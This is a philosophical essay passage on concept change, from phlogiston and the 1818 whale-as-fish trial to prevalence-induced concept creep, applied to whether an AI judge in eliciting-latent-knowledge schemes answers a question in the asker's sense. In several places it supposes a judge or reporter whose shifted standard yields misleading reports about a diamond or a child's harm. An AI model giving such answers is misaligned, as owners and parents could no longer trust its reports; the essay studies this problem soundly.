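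Some chemists learned both theories. The Irish chemist Richard Kirwan published a defense of phlogiston in 1787 and gave the theory up a few years later, when he almost certainly still understood it. Lavoisier's concepts changed in stages, and De Benedetto (2022), in *Frameworks, Models, and Case Studies*, reconstructs them at four dates from 1772 to 1789. These chemists could say what a phlogiston theorist would have answered and why they no longer agreed. Priestley understood the rival theory well enough to argue against it until he died in 1804.

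An AI's judge might therefore be able to tell a questioner truthfully that one of his concepts, as he uses it, applies to nothing. She would then have answered the original question, but her answer might be useless to him or lead him to do something foolish, which is a different risk from the one in the objection.

Christiano and colleagues would set most of this aside, because they regard miasma as too thin a concept for narrow elicitation. But phlogiston was not thin. It connected burning, breathing and the smelting of metals, and chemists used it to make confident and often correct predictions. According to Hasok Chang's *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Kitcher grants that the theory initially fit the evidence about as well as Lavoisier's, and that its defenders got into difficulty only with new findings in the 1780s. A chemist in 1775 would have judged "phlogiston" rich enough to support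 clear questions.

So the questioner can't be sure in advance that his concept is one of the safe ones. He can improve his chances by tying the question to something he can identify without the theory, as Priestley could with his vessel and his mouse. The owner of the diamond can likewise ask about the stone she put on the pedestal yesterday. Even if physicists discovered that "diamond" was as confused a concept as "phlogiston", she could still find out whether a thief had taken the stone.

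## Whale oil and the word fish, New York 1818

In December 1818, the jury in the New York case *Maurice v. Judd* had to decide whether a whale is a fish, and so what "fish" meant. Most people still used the word in the old way, and a leading naturalist explained the new usage in court. The jury therefore didn't have to reconstruct the old meaning, as historians must with Newton's "mass".

### The trial

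To protect the public from contaminated oil, New York State law required inspectors to gauge, inspect and brand all fish oil sold there, with a penalty of $25 for each uninspected barrel. Samuel Judd bought three uninspected barrels of whale oil. James Maurice, a fish oil inspector, sued him for the $75, and Judd pleaded that whale oil was not fish oil.

According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts, in *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, Maurice's lawyers cited scripture and offered evidence that people commonly took "fish oil" to include whale oil. The King James Bible would have helped them, since a "great fish" swallows Jonah in the Old Testament and the Gospel of Matthew calls the same animal a whale. Judd's main witness was Samuel Latham Mitchill, a former US senator and a professor of natural history, who testified that "a whale is no more a fish than a man". *Trying Leviathan*,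 D. Graham Burnett's history of the case, follows the courtroom argument over Linnaeus's classification of animals.

The jury took 15 minutes to find for Maurice. Judd asked for a new trial. Richard Riker, the city's Recorder, who had presided, put off his decision because the legislature was considering a new fish oil bill. The new law limited inspection to fish liver oil. Riker took this as a sign that the old law had covered whale oil, and he refused the new trial. Maurice resigned because he thought his post was worth too little under the new law.

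Riker's inference is not very strong. Legislators may narrow a law because it covered too much, but they also rewrite laws that a court has read in a way they never intended. The published account of the trial is also biased, since its author, William Sampson, was one of Maurice's lawyers.

### What Mitchill answered

Mitchill answered the zoological question of whether whales belong to the class that naturalists call fish. Linnaeus had moved them out of that class in 1758, and Mitchill was right that they did not belong to it.

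The jury had to decide whether "fish oil", as the legislature had used the phrase in the law, included whale oil. Legislators could have used "fish" in its everyday sense, whatever naturalists thought of it. Mitchill came close to admitting this when he added that "nobody pretends to the contrary nowadays except politicians and lawyers", since politicians had written the law.

Even the everyday meaning of "fish" might not have settled the matter, because a product's name doesn't always describe what it is. Coconut milk, for example, isn't milk. A dealer could have believed that whales were fish without ever selling whale oil as "fish oil", or agreed with Mitchill that they weren't and still called it fish oil out of habit.

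Mitchill is a fair model of the informed judge. He had mastered a better ontology, and when he heard a question in familiar words, he confidently answered it using his new concept. By the rough test for telling enrichment from replacement, he had replaced the old concept, since many people who understood the facts still called whales fish. Aristotle had known that whales and dolphins breathe air and suckle their young, and whalemen saw the lungs and the milk for themselves. In *Moby-Dick* (1851), Herman Melville's narrator lists Linnaeus's reasons, reports that two Nantucket friends found them insufficient, and declares that the whale is a fish. Melville was joking, but the joke depends on a narrator who knows the anatomy and isn't persuaded by it.

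The court avoided Mitchill's mistake, if it was one, by leaving the classification to twelve jurors who used the word "fish" as their neighbors did. Mitchill supplied facts that any juror could follow. Developers could copy this arrangement by having the informed judge describe what happened and letting untrained people decide whether the diamond is still there. But this works only if the judge can describe what happened in words they know, which a severe ontology mismatch may prevent.

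### What earlier speakers said about whales

Mark Sainsbury discusses the trial in a short paper, "Fishy Business" (2014), and asks what earlier speakers said when they called whales fish. They may have said something false about fish, or something true using a broader concept than ours. Or their use of the word may have left undecided whether it applied to whales, as LaPorte's view of scientific naming would suggest.

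Koch (2021), in *Why Conceptual Engineers Should Not Worry About Topics*, presents the case that earlier speakers who called whales fish spoke falsely. In the thirteenth century, "meat" meant almost any solid food, so if we argued with someone from that time about whether potatoes are meat, we would talk past each other. An argument about whether whales are fish feels different, because we seem to be right and the earlier speaker wrong. Semantic externalists can explain this by saying that "fish" always referred to a natural kind whose extension never included whales, and that people later corrected their use of the word. If so, Mitchill answered the everyday question correctly, though perhaps not the legal one.

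This explanation works only if "fish" refers to a natural kind, and modern biology makes that doubtful. Many biologists now recognize only groups that contain an ancestor and all its descendants. The smallest such group that contains the cod, the shark and the lungfish also contains every land vertebrate, because lungfish are more closely related to us than to cod. If "fish" refers to that group, whales are fish and so are people. Mitchill's statement that a whale is no more a fish than a man is then true, but not in the sense he intended. An externalist can avoid this by saying that "fish" refers to animals with a certain body plan, but the samples alone give no reason to choose body plan over ancestry.

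Sainsbury and Michael Tye have also defended a theory on which a concept's origin makes it the concept it is. On this theory, Mitchill and the jurors could have shared a single concept of fish, inherited from the same ancestors, while applying it to different animals. An informed judge could likewise keep her concept of a diamond through any amount of training. But this would do little to help the diamond's owner, because the judge may still apply the concept by a new standard and answer "yes" when the owner would answer "no".

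### Carnap's fish and piscis

Rudolf Carnap used the same word to explain how science improves concepts. *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) describes explication, the task of replacing an inexact concept with an exact one. His example was "fish", which had once meant roughly an animal that lives in water. Zoologists replaced it with a concept he called "piscis", a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water and has gills throughout its life. The new concept excludes whales and seals, which the old one included.

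Carnap gave four criteria for a good replacement.

- **Similarity.** People should be able to use the new concept in most of the cases in which they have used the old one, though considerable differences are allowed.
- **Exactness.** The rules for using the new concept should be exact enough to give it a place in a system of scientific concepts.
- **Fruitfulness.** The new concept should allow scientists to state many general laws.
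- **Simplicity.** The new concept should be as simple as the other three criteria permit.

Piscis does well on fruitfulness because animals with gills and cold blood share many other features, while a whale, a herring and an oyster share little except living in water. Whether it does well on similarity depends on which uses of the word "fish" we count. There are about 90 species of whales, dolphins and porpoises and more than 30,000 species of fish, so excluding whales would make little difference to someone cataloguing species, but a large one to an oil inspector, because so much of the oil in his city came from whales. A concept similar enough to the old one for zoology may therefore be quite wrong for a particular question.

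Carnap also denied that zoologists had refuted the belief that whales are fish. Since "fish" had meant something like "animal living in water", applying the word to whales was not false. He thought that zoologists had changed the rules of the language, though factual discoveries had given them a reason to. History supports him, since people had known for two thousand years that whales breathe air, but in the eighteenth century zoologists gave this fact more weight in classification. On Carnap's account, Mitchill was offering the jury a different concept, not correcting an error.

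### Strawson's objection

In the passage of his 1963 reply to Carnap that later philosophers cite most often, P. F. Strawson says that to lay down rules for exact scientific concepts is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject" (quoted in Kocurek, *What Topic Continuity Problem?*). Someone puzzled by an everyday concept wants to understand that concept, and a better one for laboratory use won't help.

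Koch points out that this argument depends on Strawson's view of philosophy. Strawson thought philosophers should describe the concepts people already use, much as a grammarian describes the rules speakers already follow. If so, even a small change to a concept is beside the point. But the diamond's owner wants to know where her diamond is, not to have her concept described, so Strawson's own argument doesn't apply to her.

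In *Fixing Language* (2018), Herman Cappelen generalized the worry to every proposal that gives a word a new extension. McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, quote his statement that people who answer with the changed word have "the illusion of an answer", while "the old questions are not being answered". This is very close to the case against the informed judge, but Cappelen was writing about conceptual engineering, in which people try to improve a concept on purpose. The judge's concepts may change as an unintended side effect of her training.

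Kocurek breaks the worry into three claims: engineering a concept means replacing it, replacing it changes the topic, and changing the topic is bad. Some philosophers reply that the topic can stay the same when the concept changes, and others reply that changing the topic may do no harm.

### Same topic

Cappelen answers that topics are coarser than meanings. His evidence is how we report speech. If one person calls Serena strong for a tennis player and another calls her strong for a celebrity, we can report that both said Serena is strong, although they used different standards. Cappelen calls this samesaying, and takes it to show that two people can share a topic even when their words differ in extension. It also works across time, since we can report what people in the eighteenth century said about salad, though they would have applied the word to different dishes.

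The whale case passes this test easily, because it sounds natural to say that Mitchill denied, and Maurice's lawyers maintained, that whales are fish. So on Cappelen's account they were disagreeing about the same topic. But the test does not help decide whether Judd owed $75.

Belleri (2021), in *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering*, argues that samesaying is unstable. Her example is a prisoner whose treatment caused organ failure. The United Nations defines torture as severe suffering inflicted for certain purposes, while a US Justice Department memorandum required pain as severe as that accompanying death, organ failure or lasting loss of a bodily function. Reports based on either definition would state that the prisoner was tortured, and for many purposes they say the same thing. A journalist could reasonably insist that they don't, because the reports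 would have contradicted each other if the prisoner's organs had survived. Belleri thinks someone can always raise this kind of objection. Cappelen accepts that people can dispute whether a topic is the same, but Belleri replies that this leaves his account of little use in particular cases.

Samesaying would require very little of an informed judge. If nobody has touched the stone, we can report that the owner and a structure-only judge both say the diamond is on the pedestal. We can't tell from that report what the judge would say about a perfect copy.

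Kocurek uses a stricter model of topics, which he takes from the philosopher David Lewis. A question divides the possible situations into cells, one for each complete answer, and a statement is on topic if it picks out one or more whole cells. Suppose a barrel holds cod oil, whale oil or linseed oil, and the jury counted whale oil as fish oil.

| Question | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Is it fish oil in the jury's sense? | cod, whale | linseed |
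| Is it fish oil in Mitchill's sense? | cod | whale, linseed |

If Mitchill answers "no", the oil could still be whale or linseed. That answer overlaps both of the jury's cells, so it is off topic and doesn't settle the jury's question. His "yes" also doesn't match a whole cell, because it gives more information than the jury asked for, but it does settle the question, since cod oil is fish oil in both senses.

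This gives a rule that developers could use. With Y and Y_J again as the situations in which the right answer and the judge's answer are "yes":

- if Y_J lies inside Y, the asker can rely on the judge's "yes" but not on her "no";
- if Y lies inside Y_J, the asker can rely on the judge's "no" but not on her "yes";
- if neither lies inside the other, the asker can't rely on either answer.

Mitchill's concept of fish was narrower than the jury's, whereas the structure-only concept of a diamond is broader than the owner's, because it also counts a perfect copy. So the owner should believe a structure-only judge who says that the diamond is gone, but should ask more if she says that it is still there. The judge would only have to report whether her concept has become broader or narrower, not every difference, but even this requires some grasp of the old concept.

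### Same function

Other philosophers look for continuity in what people use a concept for. Sally Haslanger gives the example of "family", which now covers more kinds of household than it did in 1950. She argues that it is still the same concept because people still use it to keep track of how they organize domestic life, including intimacy, raising children and sharing property.

Belleri objects that we can describe a concept's function broadly or finely, and that the evidence doesn't favor either description. "Family" may have kept the function of tracking domestic life, or its function may have changed from tracking domestic life organized around marriage to tracking domestic life under other rules. "Fish" has the same problem. Excluding whales makes the concept worse if its function was to separate creatures people take from the water from those they raise on land, but better if its function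 was to group animals people could generalize about.

The trial suggests a partial answer. The phrase "fish oil" in the inspection law had a recorded purpose, which was to protect the public from contaminated oil. Whale oil can be contaminated as easily as cod oil, so that purpose favors Maurice. Looking for the function of the word "fish" by itself may be hopeless, since cooks, priests, whalemen and anatomists all used it. But a person who asks a question can usually state her reason for asking, even if her words have served many other purposes.

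However, purpose can't replace meaning. Dealers could also sell contaminated vinegar, but no inspector could have collected a penalty for it under a law about fish oil. For function to protect the original question, an informed judge must both know why the asker wants the answer and keep to what the words could have covered. A judge who knew only the purpose might answer the question she thought the owner should have asked.

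### When the asker permits a change

Belleri accepts that the subject sometimes changes. She distinguishes semantically conservative inquiries, in which a key word must keep its meaning, from semantically progressive ones, in which its meaning may change. When a child asks an adult whether fish lay eggs, or a scientist counts the fish in a lake, the inquiry is normally conservative. Astronomers began a progressive inquiry when they found that Pluto was one of many similar objects beyond Neptune, at least one of them apparently larger. In 2006 they met to decide on a better definition of "planet", so it would be unfair to fault them for not using the old one. For Belleri, a progressive inquiry remains the same inquiry because it still aims to answer the question that began it.

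Both kinds of inquiry took place in New York. The court's inquiry had to be conservative, because it would have been unfair to penalize or excuse Judd under a meaning the legislature had not used. The legislature's inquiry was progressive, since it was free to choose which oils to inspect and what to call them. Its term "fish liver oil" avoided the argument about whales.

Belleri writes that if inquirers revise "fish" while asking whether whales are fish, it may become unclear what they are asking. She suggests that they might do better to drop the question and ask something more precise, such as whether whales breathe through gills. That question would suit a naturalist, but it would not have helped the court. Jurors could side with Maurice without believing that whales had gills, so the answer "no" would not have settled the case.

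Kocurek similarly distinguishes two readings of one question. A child with a school worksheet who asks "What is a planet?" wants information about planets, as people now use the word. An astronomer who asks it at a conference on definitions is inviting colleagues to decide what to count as a planet. A new definition is on topic for the astronomer but not for the child.

The diamond's owner is in the child's position. She has not invited anyone to improve her concept of a diamond, so her inquiry is conservative, and Belleri concedes that the objection has force for conservative inquiries. Belleri's distinction can therefore defend an informed judge only if the asker has agreed beforehand to let the meaning change. People might sensibly agree to this for some questions, such as whether an ecosystem is healthy, where they suspect their own concept is crude. They would also have to say how far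 the meaning could change, since Belleri accepts that a large enough change turns an inquiry into a different one.

She also recommends that people state any change of meaning in their answers. A judge who followed this advice might say, "Yes, the diamond is there, if a perfect copy counts." That would be enough to warn the owner, but the judge must first notice the change, and Belleri allows that inquirers may revise a word's meaning without thinking of themselves as doing so. Historians can reconstruct such a change afterward, but the owner needs to know about it before she approves a plan.

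### Do topics matter?

Koch would drop the discussion of topics. He thinks that when philosophers ask whether a revision has gone too far, they treat three questions as one: whether the new concept is worth adopting, whether it should keep the old word, and whether it is still the same concept. He argues that sameness of topic doesn't settle either of the first two, and that the answer to the third doesn't affect what anyone should do.

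Koch asks us to imagine two philosophers, Andy and David, who persuade their community to extend the concept of belief to information that people store on devices they can easily consult. A third philosopher, Susan, then convinces everyone that the new concept changes the topic. Koch thinks this gives nobody a reason to abandon the concept, because if it was useful before Susan spoke, it still is. He also cites Kate Manne's proposal to use "misogyny" for hostile social forces that keep women in their place, where most people had used it for a trait of individual men. Someone who uses the word in Manne's sense is probably not saying the same thing as someone who uses it in the older sense, but the proposal may still be good.

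Koch's argument is right about the New York legislature. If a philosopher had shown in 1819 that "fish liver oil" was a new topic, no legislator would have had a reason to restore the old law. But the argument is less helpful to Judd, who had bought his barrels under that law and needed to know what it covered. Koch's argument concerns people choosing concepts for their own use, whereas an informed judge is answering someone else's question. Her new concept can have merits without fitting that question.

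Koch's advice to ask directly about what matters is still useful. We don't need a theory of topics to ask whether the judge's "diamond" applies to a perfect copy. To meet Koch's standard, a judge would have to explain what her words now apply to and why. The asker could then decide whether to accept the answer, regardless of whether either of them called this a change of subject.

McPherson and Plunkett prefer to keep the phrase "topic continuity" and make it more precise. They propose that it cover six kinds of continuity, each of which comes in degrees. How much each kind counts, and how much continuity is enough, depends on the interests of the people in the conversation. Here is how the six might apply to a community that stops counting whales as fish.

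| What might continue | What happens when "fish" excludes whales |
|---|---|
| Direct communication | A naturalist and an oil dealer misunderstand each other until one of them explains |
| Real disagreements | Some disputes about whether whales are fish become disputes about a word |
| Reports of what others said | We can still say that Maurice thought whales were fish |
| What the word represents | No change for cod, but a change for whales |
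| What mattered to earlier users | A naturalist keeps most of it, but an oil inspector may lose it |
| Usual inferences | "It's a fish, so it has gills" improves, but "It's a fish, so its oil needs inspecting" becomes unreliable |

An anatomist could reasonably conclude from this table that the topic had continued, while Judd and Maurice, who cared only about whale oil, could conclude that it hadn't. McPherson and Plunkett would say that both are right in their own conversations. This seems to describe the trial better than any single test does, and it explains why Mitchill was so confident and still lost.

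It also raises the question of whose interests should count when a judge answers an asker. McPherson and Plunkett count the interests of everyone in the conversation, and they see no reason to give earlier users of a word the final say, since those users may have been confused about what mattered. That is reasonable for a community choosing its future vocabulary. But if the informed judge's interests count as much as the owner's, a judge who has come to care only about crystal structure can help make her own answer count as on topic. So their account would have to let the owner alone set the weighting, and the judge would have to learn it from her before answering. The owner may not be able to weigh distinctions she has never met, though she can say at once that it matters to her who has the diamond.

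### The old problem

*The Old Problem Problem* (2026) argues that Strawson's objection hides a deeper one, that conceptual engineers may fail to solve the original problem even if they don't change the subject. The paper responds to both objections, aiming for a more pluralist picture of what conceptual engineering involves.

The whale case shows that people can talk about the same thing without settling the original question. Even if everyone at the trial had agreed, by whatever test, that Mitchill and the legislature were talking about the same thing, Judd still wouldn't have known whether he had to pay for three uninspected barrels. The diamond's owner could face the same problem. A judge might talk about the owner's stone, keep the old word and explain every change in how the judge uses it, but still report the stone's condition in terms that leave the owner unable to tell whether to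 call the police.

To address this stronger worry, an informed judge would have to know what decision depends on the answer and give an answer that settles that decision. In New York, Mitchill could easily have done this by saying that naturalists no longer counted whales as fish, that most of his neighbors still did, and that he had no special knowledge of which sense of the word the legislature had used. This would have disappointed Judd's lawyers, but it would have given the jury what it needed from a naturalist.

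## What counts as harm

Naturalists changed their use of "fish" openly, but people often change their standards for harm without announcing it. Someone whose standard has changed may believe she has only learned more about the world, and then she won't think to warn anyone.

### Two ways to learn that something is harmful

In 1904 J. Lockhart Gibson, a doctor in Brisbane, traced lead poisoning among local children to the paint on their houses. Parents who heard about this learned that paint could cause blindness and paralysis, but their standard for harm stayed the same, because they already counted both as harm.

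The Children Act 1989, under which English courts decide whether to take children into care, defines harm as ill-treatment or the impairment of health or development. In 2002 Parliament added that a child may suffer impairment from seeing or hearing someone else's ill-treatment. This only named another cause of impairment, which a court still had to find. By contrast, the Domestic Abuse Act 2021 changed what it takes to be a victim. Under that Act, a child who sees or hears the abuse of a parent is a victim too, and nobody has to show an impairment.

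A person calls an event harmful if she believes it leads to at least one outcome that she counts as harm. Gibson's finding added blindness to the outcomes that people believed peeling paint leads to. The 2021 Act in effect added something that everyone already knew happened to the outcomes that count as harm. Either change can turn "not harmful" into "harmful", and people may announce either by saying "We now know that this is harmful."

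Suppose an AI runs a nursery, and parents ask whether anything harmed their children today. The AI's ontology includes a brain state, D, that no parent has heard of. After months of training, the judge says that D is harmful. She may have found that D leads to panic attacks years later, which is enrichment. Or she may have paid so much attention to D that she now counts it as harm in itself, which is replacement. In that case, she will report harm on days when, by the parents' standard, nothing bad happened. She may not be able to tell which of the two occurred, because she learned what D is and what it does in the same lessons.

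The parents could ask her what D leads to. If she says "panic attacks", they will recognize the harm. If she can only say that D is bad for a child, they should suspect that her standard has changed, though D might lead to something terrible that they have no word for.

Real standards can change for both reasons. In 1991 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) lowered the level of lead in a child's blood that called for concern from 25 to 10 micrograms per deciliter, because researchers had found damage at lower levels. Since 2012 the CDC has used a reference value that picks out the 2.5% of young children with the most lead. This value was first set at 5 micrograms and was lowered to 3.5 in 2021 because children's lead levels had fallen. A child with 4 micrograms was therefore below the line in 2015 and above it in 2022, although lead had not become more poisonous. The CDC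 explains that the value is not a threshold for toxicity, but a doctor who knew only the numbers could easily think the later reductions reflected new evidence of harm.

### Blue dots, threatening faces and unethical proposals

The CDC deliberately ties its line to how much lead other children have. People seem to do something similar without intending to, as Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. In their simplest experiment, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, each for half a second, and had to say whether each one was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and half of the first 200 came from the blue end. That share never changed for one group of students, while for the other it fell in steps to 6% by the 351st dot and stayed there.

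The first group judged each shade at the end much as they had at the beginning. The second group began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Levari and colleagues named this prevalence-induced concept change and found it in all seven of their experiments.

| Question | People | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this dot blue? | 21 | Blue dots fell from 50% to 6% | More shades counted as blue |
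| Is this dot blue? | 39 | The same, but participants knew that the fall was coming | More shades counted as blue |
| Is this dot blue? | 91 | The same, but some participants had instructions or payment to stay consistent | More shades counted as blue |
| Is this dot blue? | 37 | The fall was sudden for some participants | More shades counted as blue |
| Is this dot blue? | 22 | Blue dots rose from 6% to 50% | Fewer shades counted as blue |
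| Is this person a threat? | 48 | Threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% | More faces counted as threats |
| Should this research go ahead? | 84 | Unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4% | Participants rejected more ambiguous proposals |

Judging the research proposals comes closest to judging harm. Levari and colleagues had several hundred other people rate the proposals beforehand, and used the average ratings to sort them into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, students became more likely to reject the ambiguous ones.

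One defense of the informed judge is that we can ask her to answer as she would have answered before. Levari and colleagues' experiment with instructions bears directly on this defense. They told some students to judge a dot the same way if they saw it again, and offered others a $10 bonus as well if they were among the five most consistent. The instruction alone did not help. In the statistical model, the shift was 22.0 without it and 27.8 with it, on a scale useful only for comparison. Adding the bonus reduced the shift to 15.3, about 30% less than with no instruction, but did not remove it.

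This is good evidence that people can fail to keep a standard constant even when they try. It is weaker evidence that they don't notice the change, since Levari and colleagues don't report measuring whether the students were aware of it. The shift also occurred mainly in the middle of each range. Nobody began to call the most purple dots blue, so the experiments don't show that people change their answers in clear cases.

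A change limited to unclear cases matters more for "harm" than for "diamond", because much of what happens to people is a mild or disputed harm. Suppose the nursery's AI learns to avoid everything that hurts children badly. The judge will see few serious injuries and may start to report harm when a child loses a game. This could annoy the parents, but the opposite change is more dangerous. A judge who trains on thousands of simulated disasters may come to regard a broken arm as trivial, just as students who saw more blue dots became stricter about which dots they called blue.

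Not every change of this kind is a mistake. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas when yellow ones run out, but that a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. "Harm" seems to be like "assault" in that its standard should stay fixed as cases become rarer. Parents who ask whether their child came to harm aren't usually asking for a comparison with other children.

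### Why the boundary moves

The psychologist Robert Wilson reanalyzed the data in 2018 and explained the shift by the order in which people see things. Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, describe his model. The probability that someone calls the current dot blue is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* = β₀ + β_f *f* + β_F F + β_C C.

Here *f* is the color of the current dot, F is a running total of the colors of recent dots, and C is a running total of the person's recent answers. The βs are weights, and β₀ is her general tendency to answer "blue". A negative β_F means she sees each dot in contrast with the ones before it, and a positive β_C means she tends to repeat her answers.

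In an example with invented numbers, a borderline dot has *f* = 0, and β₀ = 0, β_F = −2 and β_C = 1. After an even mix of dots and answers, F and C are 0, so she calls the dot blue half the time. After a run of mostly purple dots, F might be −0.5, which raises the probability that she calls it blue to 73%. If she has also been answering "not blue", C might be −0.5 too, which lowers the probability to 62%.

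Wilson found these effects even when the share of blue dots never changed, and he could use them to predict how far people would shift when it did. On this account, people in the experiments always judged by comparison, and what they compared against changed, so they may not have acquired a new concept of blue. The effect then looks less like lasting replacement, but the problem with the judge mostly remains, because her answers would still depend on what she happened to see beforehand.

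Devine and colleagues repeated the dot and research-proposal tasks with 60 younger adults and 60 older adults, the older group averaging about 70. The older adults shifted less in both tasks, perhaps because they were more inclined to repeat their earlier answers. If so, the habit that kept them steady would also stop a judge from correcting a real error.

The effect also depends on the range of examples. Albrecht and Spektor write in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that Levari reported in 2022 that the effect shrinks or disappears if the rarer category also comes to include more extreme examples. They say it is still unclear whether the effect is temporary or a lasting change to the category. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract, reports that the mix of colors people see also affects how similar the colors look to them, even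 when they aren't asked to sort them. This suggests that the change involves more than which button people prefer to press.

A failed replication calls for a little caution. In 2022 Sean Devine and others reported that young women who saw more and more thin bodies became more likely to call other bodies overweight. Clearer Thinking, which reruns published psychology experiments, repeated the experiment with 201 women, compared with 419 in the original, and found no significant effect. It attributed this mostly to the original design, which it had copied. Participants' judgments shifted most for bodies with a body mass index between about 23 and 32, but the experiment counted everything above 19.79 as overweight, so women in the changing group saw few bodies in that range.

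The most useful result for developers is that feedback can make people narrow a category, rather than widen it, as examples become rarer. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, analyzed the answers of 51 people who judged dots both with and without feedback on whether each answer was right. When blue dots fell from 50% to 10% of the total, people called more shades blue without feedback, as before, but fewer with it. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they keep saying "no" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms and become stricter. They found the same reversal with rounded and bumpy shapes, and in that experiment people who had feedback first showed no widening when it later stopped.

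Developers could therefore mix cases the parents have already judged into the judge's work, and tell her when she disagrees with the parents. This would keep her closer to their standard, and the benefit might last for a while. But the parents can give feedback only on cases they understand, and a judge who learns that real harms are rare may begin to miss some.

A machine trained on human answers could develop its own bias. Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network to sort numbers into two categories, one of which became rare halfway through. On a test with the same imbalance, it recognized essentially all of the common category but only 61% of the rare one. This is the opposite of what Levari's students did, but it resembles what people do with feedback, perhaps because the network learned from correct labels. If the same thing happened to a reporter, it might report too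 little harm even though the judge who trained it reported too much.

### Concept creep

The experiments lasted about an hour at most, but the psychologist Nick Haslam argued in "Concept Creep" (2016) that something similar has happened over decades. He found that psychologists had widened the concepts of abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice in two directions. Vertical creep extends a concept to milder cases. Horizontal creep extends it to new kinds of case, as when researchers who had studied bullying among schoolchildren began to study it among office workers. Haslam thought the main cause was a growing sensitivity to harm.

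Levari and colleagues suggested that their experiments might explain this. As serious aggression declines, people may count milder behavior as aggression and not see how much things have improved. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found some support for this, though the effects were small. When clear symptoms became rarer, people counted some symptoms as mental illness that they would otherwise have excluded. *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression* describes another possible explanation, the "prevalence inflation hypothesis", in which the concept grows because mental illness seems common. High estimates of mental illness lead to awareness campaigns, which encourage people to interpret ordinary distress as illness, which raises the estimates again.

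Researchers have tested Haslam's account on large collections of text. Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam (2019) examined which words appeared near the words for harm in psychology journal abstracts from 1980 onward. They found that "addiction" had spread from physical dependence on drugs to gaming and the internet, and that "trauma" had moved toward psychological injury. But Xiao, Baes, Vylomova and Haslam (2023) found that the words around "anxiety" and "depression" had become more severe since 1970, though they had expected both terms to have come to mean something milder.

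Such studies can show that people use a word more widely, but not why. If "trauma" now appears near "neglect", psychologists may have discovered that neglect causes the lasting symptoms they always called trauma, or they may have stopped requiring those symptoms. In the earlier notation, we can't tell from the text whether K or H changed.

Some critics think many of these changes are moral progress. Mina Cikara argued this in "Concept Expansion as a Source of Empowerment", a reply to Haslam. Sexual harassment is a plausible example. Before campaigners in the United States popularized the term in 1975, women whose bosses groped them had no common name for it, and many people dismissed it as flirting. Yet most of those people would have agreed that making a woman choose between humiliation and her job harms her. If so, the change was enrichment, because people applied an old standard to facts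 they had ignored. Someone who asked in 1970 whether women came to harm at work would then get a truer answer to the same question after the change.

This doesn't fit every case. It is harder to argue that people in 1970 were already committed to counting a single rude remark as bullying, since researchers normally required bullying to be repeated. A wider concept may still be better, as the critics say, but the asker who wants her original question answered needs to know whether the concept changed as well as whether it improved.

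### Does extending a concept require values?

"Harm" is a value-laden word, so values unsurprisingly affect how people extend it. Robert Miles's *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* argues that values also affect how people extend factual words. He describes ELK as attractive partly because developers could train an AI on neutral questions, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and let people decide what to do. But if values affect how people revise even factual concepts, an AI can't learn those revisions from neutral answers alone.

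*Implications of automated ontology identification* gives an example from a paragliding event. The organizers separated licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local license. Suppose every earlier pilot had both a license and experience, or neither. The earlier sorting then fits two rules, one about paperwork and one about skill. If the organizers mainly want to obey the law, they should put the visitor with the unlicensed pilots. If they want to know who needs watching, they should put her with the licensed ones. Who held which license was always a matter of fact, but that didn't determine how to extend the category to her.

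The nursery could face the same problem with harm. Until now, whatever set a child's development back also upset the child. Suppose the AI discovers a sound that keeps children content but leaves them slightly less curious. Parents who care most about happiness may say the sound harmed nobody, while parents who care most about development may say it harmed every child. Their past answers all agree, so the training data doesn't distinguish between these two views of harm.

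The essay also has a more formal argument, which runs as follows.

1. Start with a set of cases that people can label correctly.
2. Suppose there is a method that always produces a safe reporter, one that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and that can always answer "yes" correctly in at least one new case.
3. Add the new cases to the training data and run the method again.
4. If the method never gets stuck, repeating it could eventually answer every case, however strange.

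Such a method would capture how people want to extend their concepts without any information about their values. The essay calls this implausible and concludes that no such method exists. A method that stopped at the right point would have the same problem, because it would have to identify which situations would make people revise their concepts, and that also depends on their values. The essay acknowledges that this argument is not a proof.

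Commenters raised several objections, including that repetition can't create information. If the original labels determine the right answer to a strange case, the method could have worked it out immediately, and if they don't, more rounds won't help. The reply was that this is true but leaves open how much the labels contain. They may contain more about values than the essay suggests. People who answer thousands of questions about harm reveal a lot about their values, even if they are never asked about them directly.

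Another objection was that no reporter is perfectly safe. If each round has a 0.1% chance of adding a wrong label, the chance of 1,000 rounds without an error is only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A system could instead become less confident the further it gets from the original cases. That seems sensible and removes the paradox, but the system will then provide little information about the unfamiliar cases for which people wanted it.

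The most important objection is that a reporter may answer "ambiguous". People don't need to decide which arrangements of molecules count as a person to make sure that nobody is burning in a volcano. An AI can look for plans whose outcome is clearly good and ignore any whose outcome is unclear. The reply is that recognizing ambiguity also takes values. To a system that knows nothing about what people want, turning a dog into its mirror image may look as harmless as turning it around, so the system may not flag the question of whether the dog is healthy as ambiguous.

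The objection seems largely right about diamonds. A cautious reporter could treat every unfamiliar change as ambiguous and lose little, because there are many ordinary ways to leave a stone on a pedestal. The objection works less well for harm. Almost anything the nursery does will make some child slightly bored, tired or jealous, so an AI that avoided every plan with a debatable effect might have no plans left. It would need the parents' values to decide which debatable effects are serious enough to count.

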